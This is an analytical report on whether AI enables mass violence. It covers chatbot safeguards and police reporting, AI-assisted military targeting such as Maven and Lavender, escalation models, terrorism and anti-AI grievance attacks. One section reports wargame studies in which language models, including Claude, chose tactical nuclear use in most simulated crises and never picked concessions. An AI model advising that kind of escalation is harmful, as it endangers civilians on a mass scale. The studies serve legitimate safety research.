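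Some American prosecutors want more limited changes. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported on 3 December that 21 of them had written to AI companies about firearms. They asked the companies to block advice about illegal gun modifications and untraceable guns, have people review high-risk conversations, and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. They also asked for a "crisis protocol" for users who show both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent. Unlike Brobst's filter on manuals, these measures mostly apply to illegal acts or to users who have shown some sign of intending harm.

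### Surveillance and ordinary information

Companies already pass some conversations to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company informed the police. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

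Brobst's proposal to help the authorities look for suspects among people who have broken no rule would go much further than OpenAI's current practice. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data only through valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Brobst himself warns that a major attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory data collection and surveillance.

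Since a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canadians have argued about when AI companies should report users to the police. OpenAI had banned her account months earlier but had not told the police, because it saw no imminent and credible risk. The law professor Michael Geist opposes lower thresholds for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argued that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and almost everything else people write. He wants companies to publish their standards and report each year how often they give information to the authorities.

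Another law professor, Robert Diab, doubts that the companies can judge threats well. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he points out that people use chatbots to write crime novels, play games and vent their anger, and that a company seldom knows a user's psychiatric history or access to weapons. The police in Tumbler Ridge knew about both and had seized guns from the home. He expects that a legal duty to report would lead companies to send the police too many ambiguous cases and would discourage people from discussing difficult feelings.

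The numbers support his concern about false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that the company's software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the 90 planning an attack. Human reviewers could clear many of the harmless people, but only by reading their private conversations.

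Supporters of compulsory reporting accept some of these drawbacks. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes that experts screen conversations before the police get involved, but concedes that a police visit could still escalate into serious harm. Diab replies that even an independent screening body would depend on companies continuously scanning what users write.

Legislation could push companies in that direction without requiring them to report anyone. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue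 would lead companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police.

Brobst's filters would have a different drawback, since they would also refuse soldiers, mine-clearance teams, historians and journalists who have lawful reasons to read weapons manuals. Far more people need that kind of information than need detailed instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen. Brobst answers that easier access makes misuse more likely even when the information is already public. That is plausible for someone who acts on impulse and uses whatever chatbot is at hand. But if Fishman is right that modest open-weight models are good enough for many terrorists, an organised group could avoid the filters by running its own model, while commercial chatbots would still refuse lawful users.

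## The case that states gain the most

People who expect states to gain the most from AI start from the resources that governments have and armed groups lack. A government can order a model for its own purposes, while an armed group that wants to avoid a chatbot's filters has to run its own. The government also already owns the satellites, aircraft and munitions that turn a plan into a strike. AI might produce a list of a thousand targets for anyone, but a group that can hit only one of them gains little from the list.

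Kempkey and colleagues cite two forms of the argument. The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks that AI, as a general-purpose technology, could favour states that adopt it early and can integrate it at scale. The research organisation RAND suggests in a 2026 assessment that cheap uncrewed weapons may favour industrial powers, which can build them in large numbers, although it expects sophisticated weapons to still have a role. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells defence software to the states that stand to gain, calls this "a have, have-not world", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

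The argument is more about speed and labour than new destructive power, because states could kill on a mass scale long before AI. AI may let an army find and attack more separate targets in a day with fewer people.

### From sensor to strike

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision-support system (military software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans to human commanders). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account. It relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system.

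Drones and satellites record far more than people can review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Computer-vision models search the images and mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen. Maven also combines information from many sources on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such technology his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

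Errors can enter at this first step if the software mislabels what a camera has recorded. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, so current versions may do better. They measure the accuracy of labels, which people should check before anyone fires. Even when a model recognises a building correctly, old data can leave the user unaware that a barracks has become a school.

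Staff then turn a detection into a proposed strike. Maven ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Defense One (2026) describes the human stages: a specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer tells the commander about the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the list into orders. Large language models help staff search documents, interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first to do this work in Maven. A neat recommendation can hide a weak source, so an error may look more reliable at this stage than it did in the original report.

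AI saves a lot of labour in targeting, at least in training. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the more than 2,000 who staffed the targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Combat is harder than exercises because the enemy hides and civilians move around, so the full saving may not carry over.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. This step is hard to speed up safely because someone has to check whether the information is current, who is in the targeted building, and whether the military gain justifies the expected civilian deaths. Once the other steps take minutes or seconds, checking takes the longest, which gives commanders a reason to shorten it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control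 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

After the strike, analysts assessing the damage can tell from new images whether the weapon hit its intended target. To find out whether it was the right target, they have to review the original intelligence. If nobody reviews it, any faulty information may remain in use.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

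Human Rights Watch (2024) described four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of the north. "The Gospel" listed buildings and other structures to attack, "Lavender" rated people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" was supposed to show when a target was in a particular place.

The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, its AI system for finding targets. By 14 December 2023, about ten weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, an average of over 300 a day. The military said it was using AI to select many of them (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*).

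The most serious claims about Lavender come from unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) summarised but could not verify. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They also said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate, yet officers spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

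The military disputes this. According to The Conversation, it told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe the tools as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room".

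Both accounts could be true of different strikes. The officers said that most people on the list were of low importance and so received little attention. Strikes on senior commanders or large buildings could still have been checked much more carefully. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. It also warned that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the military's systems.

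If the officers' figures are right, and "90 per cent accurate" means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Killing them all would have been mass-scale violence even without counting anyone killed nearby. Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so the calculation shows how many people a modest error rate can put in danger, not how many died.

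### Iran and Ukraine

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports Stanley's official total of "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day. The monitoring group Airwars compared public figures in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) and found that the joint campaign hit roughly twice as many targets in its first days as the campaign in Gaza did.

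Official statements make clear that commanders used AI widely. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said AI did in seconds what had taken hours or days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. It is harder to tell how much of the pace of the strikes came from AI, because planners can prepare the targets for an opening day long in advance, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor.

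Much of the detail comes from the press. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Evidence about Israel's systems in this war is weaker. A researcher quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought it almost certain that Israel was using Lavender or something similar, but inferred this from Israel's conduct in Gaza. Even the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

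The deadliest known error of the campaign came on its first day, when an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, most of them children. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and that CENTCOM officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

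Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but the tool that held it had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that data were old (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Both reports can be true, because an alert that data are old does not show that a building is now a school.

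In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blame people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether people or AI are to blame is too narrow, because AI can amplify an existing failure by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Defense One goes further and treats the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. The public evidence best supports blaming people, who left bad data in place and reportedly skipped a check. The word "expediency" suggests that haste contributed, but militaries acted hastily in the opening hours of wars long before AI.

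An official explanation might settle the matter. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not released a final account. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CENTCOM completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but leaders held off on ordering the third, a standard review of the intelligence.

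The war in Ukraine is a different test because both sides can shoot back, hide and jam signals. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone video and flags about 12,000 possible Russian targets a week. The figure comes from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in September 2024, and many of these flags may never lead to a strike. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry processors that recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms when Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026. An army that can hide also reduces what its enemy gains from AI. The Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

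### Whether precision outweighs volume

Military officials reply that AI can spare civilians. Stanley (2026) told a House committee in May that advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. He argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. A tired analyst moving information by hand between eight screens may well miss a school that a single map would show. The Minab case partly supports this argument, because a system that connected the analyst's note to the target database could have prevented the strike.

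AI can also help protect civilians directly. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a tool that shows commanders more about the people and buildings around a target, and one defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection". In an army exercise, its AI assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent. These details come from an unreleased Pentagon report that The Intercept described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

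The same report shows that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. In May 2026 Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. His figure reflects how few cases the military was investigating more than how rarely it killed civilians. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that later that month he told his forces in a memo that protecting civilian life was part of "how we plan, how we target, and how we fight". The memo can't replace the staff who check for civilian harm.

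Nobody outside the military can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, and the military may not be able to either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and The Independent asked about a civilian death in 2024, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. The claim that AI makes strikes more accurate is therefore plausible but has not been tested publicly.

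Even if it is true, total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each one. The table illustrates this by supposing that 20 people each spend ten hours a day checking targets. The last two columns show how many wrong targets they would approve each day at two error rates.

| Targets per day | Time to check each target | Wrong targets if 4% are wrong | Wrong targets if 1% are wrong |
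|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 30 minutes | 16 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 40 | 10 |

Suppose AI cuts an army's error rate from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while raising the number of targets it hits from 50 a day to 400. Each strike is a quarter as likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistakes doubles from two a day to four. The lower error rate may not last, because each target now gets 30 minutes of attention instead of four hours. Even if it did, the army would hit 152 wrong targets over a 38-day campaign. If each of those strikes killed 20 people, the mistakes alone would kill about 3,000. Individually targeted strikes can therefore cause mass-scale violence without anyone intending a massacre.

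The calculation leaves out two considerations in the militaries' favour. A faster campaign might end sooner, and an army without AI might fire more artillery or drop larger bombs instead. But the calculation also leaves out civilians killed in strikes on genuine military targets, because it counts only mistaken targets. The World Health Organization put the death toll in Iran at 3,375 before the ceasefire collapsed in July 2026, The Intercept reported. That total covers the whole war, so it can't show how many people would have survived without AI.

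Much therefore depends on whether commanders use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully or to hit more targets. In Iran, the number of strikes was very high, and the staff responsible for protecting civilians had just shrunk. Restoring that staff would not require changing the software.

### How faster decisions could widen a war

Faster targeting could also bring more countries into a war. Kempkey and colleagues model how a smaller conflict might lead to a direct war between great powers:

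Risk = rate of smaller wars × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The involvement rate is the share of smaller wars that draw in great powers on opposing sides. The escalation rate is the share of those wars that create serious pressure for a direct clash, and the de-escalation rate is how often leaders then defuse the crisis. Kempkey and colleagues write the result as a probability, but it is easier to read as an expected number per year because the formula begins with a rate of wars.

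Suppose, for illustration, that ten smaller wars start each year, that great powers take opposing sides in two of them, and that one in ten of those creates serious pressure. If leaders defuse 90 per cent of such crises, the model gives 0.02 great-power wars a year, or one every 50 years. If they defuse only 80 per cent, the risk doubles to one every 25 years, so a fairly small decline in crisis management matters a great deal when it provides most of the safety.

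AI could cause such a decline by leaving less time to correct mistakes. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before ruling it out. Kempkey and colleagues also worry that autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake and that AI-generated disinformation might make it harder for leaders to communicate.

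The Cold War is Kempkey and colleagues' main evidence, but it also provides the best argument against them. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good crisis management under constant danger. The false alarms support their explanation, but the absence of a direct war can't show how close any of the proxy wars came to causing one. Proxies can also reduce the danger by letting a great power deny involvement and avoid a direct clash, and AI might improve early warning. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that this route is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, but that the increase may be small.

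In a second model, smaller wars worsen relations between great powers in general, partly by serving as testing grounds for new weapons. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange lessons from Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, because cheap drones have caused extremely heavy losses in armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour defenders can discourage aggression.

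Language models could also contribute to escalation, since systems such as Maven already use them to suggest courses of action. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

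At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because random accidents in the simulation made some moves more extreme than the player had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

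GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under time pressure, in all of its games with a deadline and 17 per cent of those without. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline and none of the others. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The games also always produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat, whereas real leaders can settle a crisis without either side being defeated.

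In a larger experiment, models chose nuclear options less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time.

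The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. An officer who asked once could easily mistake one of several possible answers for the answer the model would give every time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The large gap between the two experiments' results suggests that the setting matters a lot. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked models separate multiple-choice questions. Both experiments tested models older than the best ones available in December 2026, and neither studied how people act on a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. A language model could still draft the options that a president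 reads without breaking those promises, so experiments with human decision-makers would be a better guide to the danger.

### Force at home

Rulers also use force against their own populations, which has usually required many people. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch a country of 16 million. When rulers depend on other people to use force, some of those people may refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Amodei's greater fear is that governments will use AI to seize or keep power, partly because they would no longer depend on people who could refuse.

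A small staff can be much less likely than a large one to expose an illegal order. Suppose each member of a surveillance office has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 86 per cent in an office of 2,000 and 2 per cent in an office of 20. This calculation ignores the influence people have on one another, and a single leak rarely stops a government. But a small staff is also easier to select for loyalty.

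Kempkey and colleagues note that surveillance, censorship and predictive-policing tools already help some dictators monitor and suppress dissent, although the same tools could strengthen ordinary administration in countries with better institutions. They add that dictatorships dominated by one leader are more likely than other states to start military disputes, so technology that keeps such leaders in power could make conflict abroad more common.

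AI has not removed the need for people. Software can identify a dissident from millions of messages, but officers still have to make the arrest, and a regime that loses their loyalty is vulnerable however good its surveillance is. Governments can also weaken human checks without AI. The Intercept reported that Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's protection centre, lost his job after he spoke out about the dismantling of the centre's work.

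AI companies are another group whose refusal might matter. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company's refusal can delay a government, since integrating a new model into those networks takes a lot of work, but it offers little lasting protection while other companies are willing to supply the technology.

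## The case that motive and organisation matter more than AI tools

AI tools such as surveillance software and chatbots cannot make arrests or carry out attacks themselves. An attacker still has to want the violence, find helpers or manage without them, avoid the police and stay calm on the day. In their July 2026 brief, the computer scientist Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman, who directs the terrorism programme at CSIS, expect AI to strengthen existing trends more than it creates new forms of terrorism. These trends include violence by lone attackers, online propaganda and the shift from organisations to loose networks.

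People who make this case expect propaganda and recruitment to be among the areas that change most. A group that once needed translators and a media team can now publish its message in many languages and adapt it to different audiences. A chatbot could also do some of a recruiter's work by answering a lonely person's questions and encouraging him for months. Fake videos could add to the confusion after an attack, which already occurs without them. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student as a suspect.

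Most propaganda fails, and many people who see it reject it, so more of it doesn't necessarily produce more terrorists. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, found little evidence that AI had brought Islamic State a larger audience, more recruits or more violence. But they add that even a handful of extra recruits could be deadly, and a change that small would be very hard to detect.

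For attack planning, Byman and Subrahmanian predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Many attackers fail because they panic, lack experience or organise badly, and advice solves only some of these problems. A modest increase could also go unnoticed for years, because one attack can change the annual death toll so much that the toll is weak evidence about AI's effect. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, counted 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots. The attacks killed 50 people, about four times as many as in 2024. On New Year's Day 2025, a man driving a truck in New Orleans killed 14 people, more than the total for all of 2024.

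### How quickly terrorists adopted earlier technology

Terrorists usually prefer methods they know will work, because a failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even the September 11 hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

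Broekaert and Clarke object to the common assumption that terrorists master each new technology while governments lag behind. They describe four phases of adoption. A group's first attempts go badly. Commercial products and the group's own tactics then improve. Next, a breakthrough brings a sharp rise in effective use. Finally, governments and companies respond, and each side adapts to the other. If this is how adoption works, clumsy early attempts are poor evidence that a technology will stay harmless.

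Experts have both underestimated and overestimated how quickly terrorists would adopt new technology. Some dismissed early warnings about terrorist drones because they pictured large military aircraft, which the United States would easily shoot down. But Islamic State, without a state sponsor, adapted small drones to drop explosives. Analysts have also worried since at least 2015 that terrorists would deliver bombs in self-driving cars, but Broekaert and Clarke report that this has not happened.

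Islamic State's car bombs show how much can depend on a few people. The group made them more lethal through trial and error, but the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An AI model might have preserved some of what those engineers could explain in words, but it could not have replaced their practical experience.

Islamic State's supporters responded quickly to chatbots. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, an unofficial media outlet that supports the group published advice on using it without being traced. Official guidance took longer. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called the use of AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the ruling as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice was shallow, and included asking a chatbot for business ideas such as a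 modest-fashion label.

The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has argued that violent extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to hide and already on sale. Chatbots fit that description much better than autonomous weapons do, and trying one doesn't put an organisation at risk the way testing a new bomb does. The record of slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about new weapons than about AI advice. Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more attackers inspired by Islamic State will seek such advice.

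AI might also reduce how much organisation terrorists need. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro has described a dilemma they face: staying hidden takes time away from planning, and the messages they need to coordinate can give them away. Someone who gets advice from a model on his own computer has less need to send those messages. So even if organisation matters more than tools, a tool that reduces the need for it could still matter a great deal.

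### Why many groups limit their killing

Many armed groups already have the weapons to kill more people than they do. One reason they hold back is that they need supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that even Islamic State, which embraced horrific violence, would not want a biological attack to harm large numbers of its own constituency. This restraint is strongest against weapons that spread beyond their first victims. It does much less to protect people the group's supporters already hate.

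Armed groups that hope to negotiate with a government have to remain acceptable to it as negotiating partners. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off. In August 1998 a breakaway group, the Real IRA, gave inaccurate warnings about a bomb in the town of Omagh and killed 29 people. The public reaction was so hostile that the group declared a ceasefire within weeks, though it later resumed its attacks.

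Fear of retaliation is most likely to deter groups that have leaders, bases or territory to lose. It also restrains their sponsors. Byman and Subrahmanian expect governments such as Iran's to prefer giving limited, deniable help, partly because a group with advanced AI might develop abilities its sponsor doesn't want it to have. But this fear doesn't always prevent attacks. Hamas governed Gaza and had strong reason to expect a massive Israeli response, yet its fighters led an attack that killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. Some groups try to provoke retaliation.

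The reliability of guns and simple bombs also discourages experiments with more exotic weapons. Groups that avoid such experiments are cautious about methods but still willing to kill. Hamas and its allies relied mainly on conventional weapons, and the September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people without a bomb. If AI made an unfamiliar weapon cheap and as reliable as the older ones, even a cautious group would have good reason to adopt it.

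Most of these restraints don't apply to lone attackers, which is a problem for Byman and Subrahmanian's argument. If AI does reinforce the trend towards lone attackers, a larger share of violence will come from people who face few of these restraints, even if no new form of terrorism appears.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo also lacked those restraints, and it had far more money and scientific talent than any lone attacker. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The cult recruited many scientists and engineers, ran businesses, and pursued biological and chemical weapons.

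The cult's biological attacks harmed nobody, but its chemical attacks killed people. In June 1994, members released nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Thousands of people sought medical treatment after the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Yet a month later, the Oklahoma City bombers killed 14 times as many people as the subway attack had, with a conventional bomb and a tiny fraction of the cult's resources.

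Some of the causes were scientific. The cult's biologists didn't produce an effective weapon, and the nerve agent in the subway attack was of poor quality. Others came from how Asahara ran the organisation. He valued loyalty, moved people between ambitious projects and was dangerous to contradict. Secrecy meant that fewer members could help or point out mistakes. The subway attack was also rushed, because Asahara hoped to disrupt an expected police raid on the cult's premises, which came two days later.

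AI might have helped with the cult's scientific failures by showing members sooner that something was wrong. It could not have given them more time before the raid or made Asahara a better manager. A follower who was afraid to question him might have consulted a chatbot in private, but would still have needed the courage to report the answer.

Aum Shinrikyo is strong evidence that money, degrees and a wish to kill are not enough to kill on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that such groups will keep failing, because it is only one case and a better-run cult might have avoided several of Aum's mistakes. The police had also left Aum largely alone for years, even though its members had committed murder. Closer surveillance would have given such a group less time to experiment, but good AI might have reduced the time it needed.

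### AI as a source of grievance

In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued that AI could increase political violence by giving people new grievances and new targets, even if no attacker used it. In the formula for expected harm, this added motive would raise the attempt rate without making anyone more skilled.

He distinguishes economic grievances, such as lost jobs and data centres' use of electricity and water, from anger at governments that use AI for surveillance and war or fail to control it. The second category includes the fear that AI will cause human extinction. His third is personal harm, as when a family blames an AI company for the suicide of a relative who had long conversations with its chatbot.

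Veilleux-Lepage thinks an "accountability gap" sets AI apart. Suppose software refuses a woman's claim for benefits. Its engineers have never heard of her, and no official decided her case. With nobody obvious to blame, she may direct her anger at someone or something visible, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a data centre or the councillor who approved it. AI may also change people's lives faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can respond. He regards the belief that peaceful complaint is useless as the most consistent precondition for turning a grievance into violence.

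Two incidents in April 2026 fit this pattern. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor on 6 April after he supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a man from Texas allegedly threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Wall Street Journal story *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

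On 15 April another man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's offices and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues also describe a man who applied for a job at Anthropic under a fake name and allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children.

Opposition continued to turn threatening or destructive later in the year. In May, the Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reported that the most common threat it found online was sabotage of data centres. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described graffiti that called on people to burn data centres. That month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that local officials were facing threats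 and that police were arresting residents at public meetings.

Threats and arrests are not always evidence of violent intent. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a man told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers had frustrated him. A count of threats would include both him and someone with a weapon and a list of addresses. Arrests at meetings may also reflect how the police handle protest more than how dangerous the protesters are.

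The Counter Extremism Project cautions that the Indianapolis and San Francisco incidents do not establish a unified movement. They also do not clearly support the idea of an accountability gap. Altman runs one of the best-known AI companies, and the councillor had publicly backed the project. If the allegations are true, the attackers may have targeted people they held responsible, as Kaczynski did with computer scientists long before modern AI.

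Veilleux-Lepage accepts that hundreds of millions of people have worries like these and that very few have turned to violence. He argues only that grievance is necessary for such attacks, not that it is sufficient. That is sensible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any number of attacks would fit it. The theory would have better support if violence were more common in places where people had lost a dispute over AI and could not appeal than in similar places where they could appeal.

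History suggests that anger at a technology often leads people to destroy property rather than kill. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. In 2020, people who believed false claims about 5G and COVID-19 attacked about 90 phone masts in Britain. Anger at AI could therefore lead to many more attacks without a similar rise in deaths, although some opponents of technology do kill, as Kaczynski did with his bombs.

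Veilleux-Lepage warns that governments could make matters worse by treating opposition to AI as extremism, because that would confirm people's belief that nobody will listen. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes police analysts using the label "anti-tech violent extremism", which covers a wide range of ideologies and appears in no public FBI or Department of Homeland Security guide to domestic extremism. The analysts also discuss a small, cult-like group with an obsessive fear of AI, three of whose members face murder charges. Many AI researchers share a milder version of that fear, so fearing AI is a very poor sign that someone is dangerous.

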